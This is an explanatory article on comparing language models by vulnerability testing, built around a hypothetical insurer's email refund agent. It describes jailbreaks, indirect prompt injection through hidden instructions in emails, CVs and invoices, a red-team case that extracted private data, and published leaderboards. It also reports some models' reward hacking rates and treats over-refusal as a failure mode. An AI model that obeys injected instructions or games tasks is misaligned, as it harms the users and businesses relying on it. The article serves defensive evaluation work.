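# Using Vulnerability Tests to Choose a Language Model for Deployment

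## What vulnerability tests measure and why models are compared with them

A large language model is a program that responds to text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Fairly few companies and research groups train these models, but many more organisations use them to build chatbots, email assistants and agents, which are programs in which the model's output triggers actions such as a search or a payment. A vulnerability test attacks a model under controlled conditions and records how often the attack works. An organisation choosing between models can run the same attacks on each and weigh the results alongside price and quality of work.

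A hypothetical insurer wants an agent to read customers' email and issue refunds, and is considering three models. Outside companies host models A and B and sell access to them. Model C has open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained model, and the insurer would run it on its own machines. The insurer is comparing three candidate configurations, each consisting of one version of a model and the settings, provider's safeguards and system prompt it would run with. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which come before anything the user writes. Changing it can turn a failed attack into a successful one, so a result for "model A" is hard to interpret without its configuration.

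### The attacks

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a model that refuses to write a fraudulent sales letter may write it when the user presents it as a scene in a novel. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In direct prompt injection, a closely related attack, the user's own input overrides the developer's instructions. For example, a visitor might get a bank's chatbot to write limericks instead of answering banking questions.

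In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. The attacker need not be a user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. The attack is possible because a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one run of text, with no enforced boundary between them. Anyone who can email the insurer could attempt this kind of attack.

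Data disclosure is the release of information to someone who should not have it, as when a shop's assistant tells one customer another's delivery address. NIST's taxonomy distinguishes between stealing training data, stealing the system prompt and leaking data from users' interactions. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP, a non-profit security foundation, ranked prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second in its August 2026 list of risks to language model applications. The order reflects practitioners' judgement, and prompt injection would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to the effort security teams already put into stopping it.

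### From one attack to a rate

A test begins with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and how much effort they can make. The insurer might assume an outsider who wants a refund they are not owed, can send email but cannot see the system prompt, and will spend an afternoon on the attack. The tester uses this model to write test cases, each combining one attacker goal with one setting. In one case, the goal is a refund to the sender's account, and the setting is an ordinary complaint about a late payment with an instruction hidden in it.

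The tester gives that email to configuration A, with a dummy in place of the real refund tool. The model might summarise the complaint and ignore the hidden text, or it might request the refund. A judge then decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a simple rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. A rule is enough here, because it only has to check whether the model requested a payment to the attacker's account. If the tester runs 200 such cases and the judge finds 14 successes, the attack success rate is 7 percent (these figures are invented).

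It is harder to judge whether an attack succeeded when the harm lies in what the model writes, and the judge's errors can differ between systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80 percent of the replies from each correctly. The judge misses more successful attacks on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the expected measured success rates are 46 and 60 percent.

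The number of attempts matters at least as much. A test case may allow one attempt or hundreds, a limit called the attempt budget. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate usually counts the goals reached, regardless of how many attacks were tried on each. If a harmful request has a 1 percent chance of working on each attempt, it has about a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. So an attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the judge finds a success under a stated rule for counting attempts, and the figure means very little without that rule.

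Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, argues that the measured rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how the tester sampled the cases. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Buyers therefore need results from the same test for every candidate, because a 3 percent rate from one vendor's test cannot be compared with a 9 percent rate from another's.

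### Four kinds of test

The quickest test is a scan, in which software sends a stored collection of attack prompts to a model and scores the replies automatically. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source scanner of the same name that sends up to thousands of prompts in a run. Most such scans are static tests, meaning that the attacks do not change in response to the model, although garak also includes a module that generates new prompts from the target's replies. A scan is good at finding known weaknesses cheaply, but it will miss attacks not yet in the collection. garak also does not cover faults in the wider system, such as poor access controls.

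Derczynski and colleagues, who developed garak, call it "pointless" to treat its results as a benchmark, partly because each user customises the run and partly because a failure that matters in one context may not matter in another. A buyer can solve the first problem by running the same attacks on every candidate. The second problem remains, because the insurer has little reason to care whether someone can coax its refund agent into being rude, and a scan that counts rudeness and theft equally will mislead it.

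A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring method, meant for comparing models. Two widely cited benchmarks are small, with 520 prompts in AdvBench and 400 in HarmBench. Because the prompts are published, anyone can repeat the test, but developers can also train their models to do well on those prompts without making them more robust to new ones. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of Microsoft's own testing, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) observe that benchmarks measure harms people have already defined, so they are little help when a model gains an ability that creates a new harm.

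Human red teaming fills some of that gap. People play the attacker, look at the model's replies and try something else. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the model's replies or defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a model that usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when testers laid the same kind of instruction over an image. A text-only scan would have missed this. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's effects in the world, also credits red teaming with simulating real use to check whether existing safeguards work, which static benchmarks cannot do. But red teaming is labour-intensive, and it often produces a list of weaknesses without measuring how often each attack succeeds. Such a list is useful for repairing a system but hard to use for ranking three candidates, because a longer list may only mean that the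 tester was more inventive.

The last kind of test attacks the whole application, which includes the model and the prompts, tools, permissions, filters and approvals it will have in production. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to identify the software's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the system write a script that ran those functions, and executed the script to extract private user data. Testing the model alone could not have found this attack, because the functions and the data were not part of the model. An attack that works on the model alone can also fail against the finished product, because a filter blocks it or it needs a permission the product doesn't have.

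### Why the model matters, and how far

Models are tested on their own, even though attackers will target the assembled application, because an application can inherit its model's weaknesses. As NIST notes, a weakness in one widely used model can affect many applications built on it, and the people who build those applications did not train the model. The buyer of a hosted model can write a better system prompt, add filters and perhaps use whatever fine-tuning (further training on examples) the provider sells, but cannot redo the model's safety training. The buyer also does not control the provider's updates, so a weakness may appear or disappear after the contract is signed.

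With model C, the insurer would have more control because it could retrain the model and decide when to change versions, but it would have to do that work itself. Attackers can also download the same weights and practise on them in private. In each case, the choice of model determines much of what the insurer will later have to defend against, and the insurer makes that choice while it is still easy to switch models.

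It does not fix everything, and may not fix the most important part. David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable inside a language model, and that designers should rely mainly on ordinary, predictable software to limit what the system can do. Coker reports that OWASP advises designers to assume an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions. The insurer could cap refunds in conventional code, so that the limit would hold even if an email overrode the model's instructions. David C also recommends a stricter rule, that a model processing material from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party. Taken literally, this rule would stop the agent from issuing refunds while it reads a stranger's email.

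David C accepts that some systems cannot tolerate the remaining risk, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for them. Comparing models A, B and C will not show this by itself, because one of them will always come out best, even if none is suitable.

### Scoring well by doing nothing

A model that refuses every request would win such a comparison with an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Real models have this problem to varying degrees when they over-refuse, which means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The same paper describes how safety training that makes a model reject more harmful prompts can also make it reject more harmless ones. Researchers have built test sets for over-refusal.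 *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) uses safe prompts of twelve types, including a question about how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights.

The remedy is to measure how often the same models refuse harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tests models on 500 harmless queries and a standard set of harmful ones, then combines the results into a single score. With R2D, one of the safety methods compared, models refused harmful requests at a high rate, but often refused many more harmless ones too. Judged by attack success alone, R2D would have looked like a plain improvement. The insurer's equivalent is an agent that never pays a fraudulent refund but also turns away customers with honest claims.

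A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is less capable. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models can often read encoded text that smaller ones cannot, so an attack hidden in such an encoding may fail against a small model because the model does not understand it. In their tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were also generally better at following users' instructions, which makes a model more helpful and perhaps easier to jailbreak. A buyer who looks only at attack success rates may therefore choose a model whose low rate reflects its limited ability.

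### How red-team scores entered the choice of a model

Red teaming came to AI from the military and computer security, where it was used to show weaknesses to the people who could fix them. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. After chatbots reached the public, red teaming became part of government policy, and President Biden's 2023 executive order called for rigorous standards for red-team testing before release. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed the practice and found it valuable but ill-defined. It warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater". Meanwhile, automated tools made it easy to attack many models in the same way, and tests that had once produced descriptions of weaknesses began to produce scores, which were soon recommended to buyers.

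Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety and Security* (2024), a November article from a company that sells automated red teaming, describes how an insurer used vulnerability test results to help choose a model for a chatbot that would answer customers' questions. The insurer considered two small models from that year, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has open weights, and gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI hosts. On Enkrypt AI's own leaderboard of 116 models, the Llama model ranked 39th and gpt-4o-mini ranked 72nd. The Llama model did better on jailbreaks and bias, gpt-4o-mini did better on malware, and both did well on toxicity. The insurer chose Llama partly because of these results and partly because it wanted more control over its systems.

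This is a quite believable account of how a company chooses a model, and the second reason may have mattered as much as the first, but it is weak evidence about security. The insurer compared two existing leaderboard entries, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone attacked either model with the insurer's own prompts, documents or safeguards in place. The comparison has no category for indirect prompt injection or the disclosure of customers' data, and two of its four categories, bias and toxicity, concern offensive or unfair output more than intrusion. It also leaves out over-refusal, which a chatbot's customers would soon notice.

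The leaderboard did support the statement that one model had a lower rate than another, given those attacks, those settings and that judge. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of statement descriptive. Saying that the first model is *safer* is an evaluative claim, which requires that the two rates estimate the same thing and that this thing is related to safety in use.

A vulnerability test can show that model A failed less often than model B on that test, but even a perfect score does not show that A is secure. Kaur calculates that if a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.57 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the insurer's agent failed that often, a thousand hostile emails would lead to about six improper refunds. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test, and attackers may try others.

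## Deciding what the comparison has to settle

A good score covers only the attacks in the test, so the insurer has to decide what it is worried about before it attacks any of the three models. It can do this without access to the models, but it needs people who know how it pays refunds and how customers have cheated it before.

### The refund agent and its attackers

The agent reads each email that arrives at the insurer's claims address and looks up the sender's policy and payment history. It then replies, passes the email to a member of staff or issues a refund of up to £200. The agent would have the same tools whichever model it used. (These details and all later figures about the insurer are invented.)

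An attacker could go after the refund money or the customer records, which include addresses, bank details and some medical information. The most likely attacker is a policyholder who thinks a cleverly worded email might get them £200. Professional fraudsters are rarer, but once they find an email that works, they can send it from hundreds of addresses. Some attackers will never write to the insurer themselves. For example, a garage could hide an instruction in a repair invoice, which an innocent customer would then forward. The insurer leaves dishonest employees and people who have broken into its network out of the comparison, because the choice of model makes little difference to what they can do.

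Attackers can get text to the agent through an email's body, subject line, attachments and quoted messages. Customer records are a less obvious route. If the agent saves a note there after each email, an attacker can plant an instruction in one message and have the agent read it back while handling the next.

The worst outcomes are paying a refund that nobody is entitled to and sending one customer's details to another. A leak could cost far more than £200, but the insurer can prevent much of this risk with ordinary software that lets the agent open only the sender's record and reply only to the address on file. It will still test for leaks once it has built the agent. But refunds depend on the agent's judgment of whether a claim is genuine, so the insurer makes them the main subject of the comparison.

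*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft of NIST's attack taxonomy, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Those headings are enough for a short threat model. The insurer again assumes an outsider who wants an unauthorised refund and cannot see the system prompt. It now also assumes that this person can read the agent's replies but not the customer records, and will try for each goal up to ten times.

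The test allows ten attempts because someone could write roughly that many emails in an afternoon while reading the replies. If each attempt independently has a 0.5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^10, or about 4.9 percent. A fraudster with many addresses could make far more attempts, so the test will understate the risk they pose.

### From a threat model to a number

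In their January 2026 paper, Chouldechova and colleagues make a threat model measurable by giving it three parts. The success criteria determine which replies count as successes for the attacker. The distribution of goals describes what attackers try to achieve and how often they pursue each goal. The conditions cover the attacker's knowledge, access and effort. Together with a rule for counting attempts, these parts define the probability that an attack succeeds. The attack success rate from a test estimates that probability.

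For the insurer, an attack succeeds if the agent issues a refund that company policy does not allow, or sends a permitted refund to the wrong account. It helps to write this definition down separately from the judge, which is only an attempt to apply it. A precise definition can still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who counts a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". The insurer would make a milder version of this mistake if it counted every reply that promised a refund as a successful attack, whether or not any money moved.

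Which model does better can depend on how common each attacker goal is. Suppose attackers either claim a refund for an overpayment that never happened or try to divert a genuine refund to their own account. Model A fails in 1 percent of the overpayment cases and 10 percent of the diversion cases, while model B fails in 4 percent of both. If diversions make up 15 percent of attacks, A's overall failure rate is 2.35 percent, which is lower than B's, but if they make up half, A's rate rises to 5.5 percent. The insurer can estimate the mix from its fraud files, but those files describe people who deceived human staff, and people attacking a language model may behave differently. The insurer should therefore keep the failure rate for each goal as well as the total.

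### Two requirements for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the quantities behind the two rates must be worth comparing. In their analogy to a medical trial, nobody would accept that a new treatment was better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

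Some published comparisons of jailbreak methods give one method more tries than another. Huang and colleagues reported that their method succeeded on 89 percent of prompts against the model Llama 2 13B Chat, while an older method succeeded on 31 percent. Their method had 392 responses to each prompt, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, whereas the older method had only one response per prompt. The difference in success rates may reflect the number of tries more than the quality of the attack.

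The insurer would fail this requirement if it compared a 3 percent success rate for single attempts on model A, reported by A's provider, with the 12 percent it measured for model B over ten attempts. If each attempt on A had an independent 3 percent chance of success, about 26 percent of attackers would succeed within ten attempts, making A the worse choice even though its reported rate is a quarter of B's.

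The second requirement is measurement validity, which means that the test has to measure the quantity the tester defined. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that another team had used to compare jailbreaks. Ten were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one of the ten, would be borderline for seven and would be plainly acceptable for two. A high success rate on such prompts is therefore weak evidence about safety.

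The insurer could make the same mistake with refunds. Suppose a tester writes 100 emails meant to request improper refunds, but 20 of the requests are legitimate because the tester forgot that customers who cancel within 14 days are entitled to their money. Model A grants only those 20, and model B grants none. A's measured attack success rate is 20 percent and B's is zero, although A made no mistakes and B wrongly refused 20 refunds. A judge that makes more errors on one model's replies than on another's can distort the result similarly. Running more emails of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but would not correct these errors.

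### What NIST asks for at this stage

NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers part of this work. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary, and its intended readers include organisations that deploy AI systems. It starts with defining an evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks to suit them, then covers running the tests and reporting the results.

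*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) built on that draft in July. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network wants evaluators to settle why they are testing, define exactly what they are measuring and state what they have left out. They should also document whether a benchmark measures their target directly, measures something related to it or predicts it. For the insurer, a test that checks for improper payments measures the target directly, while a public jailbreak benchmark measures only something related, and perhaps not closely.

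Neither document is a manual for comparing vulnerabilities. NIST's draft covers automated benchmarks, and the International Network explicitly leaves out red teaming and deals mostly with what models can do. One gap is how to limit the attacker's budget. dcod.ch's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on NIST's work, gives the example of limiting an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so that no system wins by using more computing power. That limit applies to the system under test, so the insurer has to choose its own limit for the attacker.

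In August 2026, NIST released a draft of TEVV-Athlon, a broader evaluation framework, for comment. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, it too has organisations set their objectives before choosing measurements, apparently to keep evaluation from becoming a checklist.

### The candidate is a configuration

The insurer also has to specify more than the name of the model it is testing. In May 2026, Cisco published the results of attacking 15 hosted models over several turns of conversation. One was xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which customers can run with or without reasoning, a setting that makes the model work through intermediate steps before it answers. Using the same prompts and testing software, Cisco found that 88.30 percent of the attacks succeeded with reasoning off and 43.47 percent with it on.

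If a buyer had tested Grok with reasoning on and then switched it off to save money, attacks would have succeeded about twice as often as the buyer expected. This result covers one model in one company's test, and Cisco sells AI security products, so it does not establish that reasoning halves the success rate elsewhere. But it does show that a setting can matter this much. Cisco adds that it knows of no public benchmark or model card (a developer's published description of a model) that captures an effect this large.

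Testing each prompt only once can miss an effect of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Chouldechova and colleagues gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings, and collected 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. Counted by single responses, about 20 percent of attacks succeeded at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some attacks less likely to work, but gave a small chance of success to many that had almost none at lower temperatures.

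Suppose, for example, that 2 percent of single attempts succeed under each of two settings. Under the first, attacks always succeed on two test cases in every 100 and never on the others, so an attacker with ten attempts still succeeds in 2 percent of cases. Under the second, each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success in every case, so an attacker with ten attempts succeeds in about 18 percent of cases. If the insurer tried each attack only once, it would see no difference between the settings.

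It should therefore fix the following settings for each candidate before testing, and record them with the results.

| Setting | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The dated version of A and B, and a digital fingerprint of C's weights | A provider may update a model without changing its name |
| Endpoint | The service and region through which the agent reaches the model | Two services may sell the same model with different safeguards |
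| Reasoning | Whether it is on, and at what level | Grok's rate roughly halved when Cisco turned it on |
| Temperature | The exact value, or that the provider does not disclose it | It can change how much an attacker gains by trying again |
| System prompt | The full text | A change of wording can make a failed attack succeed |
| Provider's filters | Which ones are on, and how strict they are | A filter may block an attack that the model would have followed |

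With models A and B, the provider may change parts of the configuration during the test. The insurer can record the date of every run and repeat a few early cases at the end. A large change in the results would suggest that the configuration had changed.

### Identical settings or each candidate's best

The insurer could give all three models the same system prompt, temperature and reasoning level, or it could set up each one as well as it can. The International Network recommends scoring every model's output the same way, but thinks that whether to use identical prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly shows little about how it could perform with a better prompt.

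Testing the candidates with identical settings helps show which model resists the attacks better under one set of conditions, and why. This is not always possible, because a model may have no reasoning mode or a provider may not let customers turn off its filters. Testing each candidate with its best realistic settings shows which of the systems the insurer could run would be hardest to cheat, which is closer to the decision it has to make. Realistic settings exclude anything the insurer would not use in production, such as a reasoning level that takes two minutes per email.

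If the insurer's engineers know model A well and have never used C, tuning each candidate makes the test partly a measure of their experience. The insurer can reduce this effect by allowing two days to tune each candidate on practice emails that will not appear in the test. If evaluators refine a test as they go, the International Network also advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

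The insurer bases its decision on a test of each model with its best realistic settings, and runs a smaller test with identical settings to help explain the result. If B does well only with its provider's filter switched on, the insurer will know that choosing B means relying on a filter the provider could change. It might also try putting a similar filter in front of C.

### The decision rule

Before seeing any results, the insurer writes down what would make a candidate acceptable. The configuration must complete at least 85 percent of legitimate tasks, and the upper 95 percent confidence bound on its rate of unauthorised refunds within ten attempts must be no more than 5 percent.

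The bound allows for luck. If the true failure rate were above it, a result this good would occur less than one time in twenty. With 200 test cases, a candidate could fail four and still pass, but five failures would rule it out, even though that is only 2.5 percent.

The 85 percent threshold stops a model from winning by refusing everything. The insurer chose it because its staff can handle about 15 percent of the emails, and would save little time if the agent passed them more. The 5 percent threshold is based on what the insurer can afford to lose. If 300 people a year attempt a fraud and 5 percent succeed once, the insurer pays 15 improper refunds, or at most £3,000 in total. This estimate holds only if attackers work separately. If one fraudster finds an email that works and sends it from 500 addresses, the loss could be far larger, so the insurer needs a daily limit on total refunds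 whichever model it picks.

Under the rule, if no model is good enough, the agent will only draft refunds and a member of staff will approve them. If more than one passes, the insurer will choose between them on price and quality of work.

Choosing a rule after seeing the results is easier, but it also makes it easier to get the answer someone already wanted. Suppose model A is best at resisting single attack attempts, B is best over ten attempts, and C completes the most legitimate tasks. A manager who prefers A because it is cheap can argue that most real attackers give up after one email. That argument is reasonable and might be right, but the manager would probably not have made it if B had done best on single attempts. Similarly, if the threshold is 5 percent and a favoured candidate has a bound of 5.6 percent, someone may argue that the threshold was arbitrary. The more measures people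 look through, the more likely one of them is to favour a given candidate by chance.

By deciding early, the insurer also learns what data to keep. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that testers often can't correct a bad comparison afterwards unless they kept very detailed logs, and they had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing logs were not enough. If the insurer records only whether any of ten attempts worked, it cannot later calculate the success rate for three attempts. It should save every attempt with the agent's reply, any refund the agent requested and the judge's verdict.

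Sometimes the insurer will have a good reason to change the rule. Its testers might discover that the agent copies customers' bank details into its replies, which nobody had thought to prohibit. The insurer should then add a limit on such leaks, record when and why it did so, and test all three candidates again on new cases, because the old results prompted the change.

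## Drawing up a shortlist from published results

Testing a model properly takes staff time and money, so the insurer first looks at published results. Several organisations attack widely used models and publish rankings. Developers also report some of their own tests in model cards, or in longer documents called system cards. None of these tests included the insurer's refund agent, but the results can still show that a model isn't worth testing further.

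To use a published score, the insurer needs to know who ran the test, who paid for it, whose attacks they used, how many attempts they made and what counted as a success. It also needs to know how the testers accessed the model, because hosted models usually come with the provider's filters, which downloaded weights lack. Headlines rarely include these details, but a good technical report will.

### Two ways of counting jailbreaks

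FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, such as giving the model a persona or encoding the request, and adapted most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They sent these to four companies' flagship models through the companies' APIs (the interfaces that let other software use a model), so the test covered the companies' filters as well as the models.

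The attacks were tested with 360 requests for help, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team used three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in one field, then on at least half of 24 new requests, and finally on at least 75 percent of the field's full set of 72. FAR.AI calls an attack that passes all three rounds a universal jailbreak, because a malicious user could reuse it for most requests in that field.

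Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's combinations added 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), puts the cost for the other two models above $14,200.

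That last figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks include no universal jailbreak, the share of random attacks that are universal jailbreaks is probably below 0.3 percent, so someone searching at random should expect to try at least several hundred. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that the dollar figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. These figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

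The press release also claims that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once", but the count of universal jailbreaks can't show that. For example, if an attack worked on three of the eight requests in the first round, FAR.AI dropped it and did not count it in the model's total.

The automated judge may also have missed some universal jailbreaks. When Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 replies, they found it had missed 23.6 percent of the real successes. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent and not be counted as universal. They argue that these errors do not affect the comparison between models. They have good evidence for this on Grok and Gemini, but less on the Claude and GPT models, where people had few successful attacks to check. Still, judge errors are unlikely to explain a gap between 448 universal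 jailbreaks and none.

The test also leaves out adaptive attacks. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

0DIN, which rewards outside researchers for finding jailbreaks, instead reports in its *LLM Security Rankings* the percentage of its stored attacks, or probes, that succeed against each model. On 26 July 2026, the site listed "GPT-5.6" at 36 percent (617 of 1,697 probes), making it the third most vulnerable model on the list. Three days later, FAR.AI announced that it had found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol.

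The two organisations may have tested different models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the name GPT-5.6 for three models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. In its ranking, 0DIN does not specify which one it attacked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to the card, describes July and August versions of Sol in use at the same time, so even "GPT-5.6 Sol" was ambiguous by August.

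But both results could be right even if 0DIN did test Sol. A model that answers 36 percent of harmful requests under every attack would have an attack success rate of 36 percent but no universal jailbreaks, because no attack would come close to FAR.AI's 75 percent threshold. In addition, FAR.AI tested only requests about weapons and hacking, and Timm and colleagues say developers have put the most effort into safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks. 0DIN's probes may include milder requests that Sol is more willing to answer.

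The attacks also came from different sources. 0DIN runs each submission against a set of models and rewards it if it scores at least 70 percent on any of them. Its probes have therefore all worked on at least one model, whereas FAR.AI assembled two-thirds of its attacks at random. 0DIN's selection can also distort its ranking. A model that researchers were attacking when they found the probes will tend to look worse than one released later, even if the newer model has just as many weaknesses but nobody has found them yet.

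Comparing 0DIN's percentages is also risky when the number of probes differs. GPT-5.4 was also listed at 36 percent, but on 1,385 probes. If GPT-5.6 was tested on those same probes plus 312 more, it might have failed all of the extra ones or none. Its rate on the shared probes could therefore be anywhere from 22 to 45 percent, so a buyer can learn very little from its apparent tie with GPT-5.4.

By 10 September, the average success rate on 0DIN's site had fallen from 18.0 to 7.2 percent. Much of the fall probably came from changes in which models 0DIN included, rather than from models becoming safer. GPT-5.4's result had not changed, while GPT-5.6 and two Llama 4 models with rates of 62 and 46 percent had left the top five.

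Large gaps on equal numbers of probes are more informative. Llama 4 Scout failed 864 of 1,385 probes in July, and Claude 4.5 Haiku failed 187 of 1,385 in September. If the probes were the same, only a very large difference in settings could explain the gap.

### Whether to count the provider's filters

Model C is harder to place in these rankings because the insurer would run it without a provider's filters, unless the insurer added some itself. For the Safety Index it launched in December 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). This is meant to simulate what a motivated attacker could do with each model.

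Ubicloud, a cloud provider, does the opposite in its own comparison. It leaves out any prompt that the provider blocked before the model saw it, and reports those prompts separately.

Counting blocked prompts or leaving them out can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts to model A. The provider's filter blocks 800, and the model answers 40 of the remaining 200. The attack success rate is 4 percent if every prompt counts and 20 percent if the blocked ones are left out. Model C has no filter and answers 100 of the 1,000, so its rate is 10 percent either way. C therefore looks worse than A when blocked prompts count and better when they don't.

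Model A's score with the filter included is closer to what a buyer would get. The score without the filter is a better measure of the model itself, but comparing it with C's is still not quite fair, because the 200 prompts that got past A's filter may be unusually well disguised, while C's 1,000 include all the crude ones. The insurer should test C behind a filter it could run, and treat C's published score as a starting point.

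A low score without filters is still a reason for caution. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, argues in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that companies hosting an open-weight model themselves need to know it behaves reasonably by default.

The Safety Index combines five tests. Four are versions of the public evaluations FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, which checks whether a model keeps refusing when someone uses common jailbreak techniques. The score is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals.

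The weights in a combined score can decide which model comes first. Suppose model A refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and answers 70 percent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85 percent and answers 95 percent. If the refusal rate makes up two-thirds of the score, B scores higher, at 88.3 to 86.7. If it makes up four-fifths, A scores higher, at 90 to 87. The insurer should therefore compare the two rates separately, especially as its agent will mostly hear from honest customers.

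A bigger limitation for this purpose is that the index concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons. Artificial Analysis has left malicious tool calls for a future version, and these include an agent obeying a hidden instruction to pay a refund. A model that refuses every request for a bomb recipe could therefore still pay a fraudulent refund.

### Results on hidden instructions

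Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker is closer to the insurer's problem. It launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, including one for indirect prompt injection. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks, and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 percent. Anthropic's models were close behind. The rate was much higher for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 94.3 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

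The insurer's threat model allows ten attempts, so the insurer needs to adjust these figures, which are for 15. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, 94.3 percent would become about 85 percent, and 2.3 percent about 1.5 percent. But attempts may not be independent, in which case the rates for ten and 15 could be almost the same. Either way, Nemotron would be far above the insurer's 5 percent limit in a test like Gray Swan's.

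The insurer also should not assume that all of a developer's models do well on every test. The tracker also measures reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes to score well on a task without completing it. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reward hacked 62.8 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a different model from Gemini 4 Argon, so a buyer who has read that "Gemini" resists injection still has to check which one was tested.

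Developers' own reports are hard to compare because companies test different things. VentureBeat summarized what four companies had published about prompt injection, using Anthropic's system card from May 2026 and OpenAI's from April.

| Developer and model | Injection tests reported | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | A benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, an attack tool called Shade, and an internal browser test with 129 environments | Tool use, coding, computer use and browsing |
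| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | An internal test using known attacks | Connectors, which link the model to other services |
| Google, Gemini 3.x | None | None |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks | Agent tasks |

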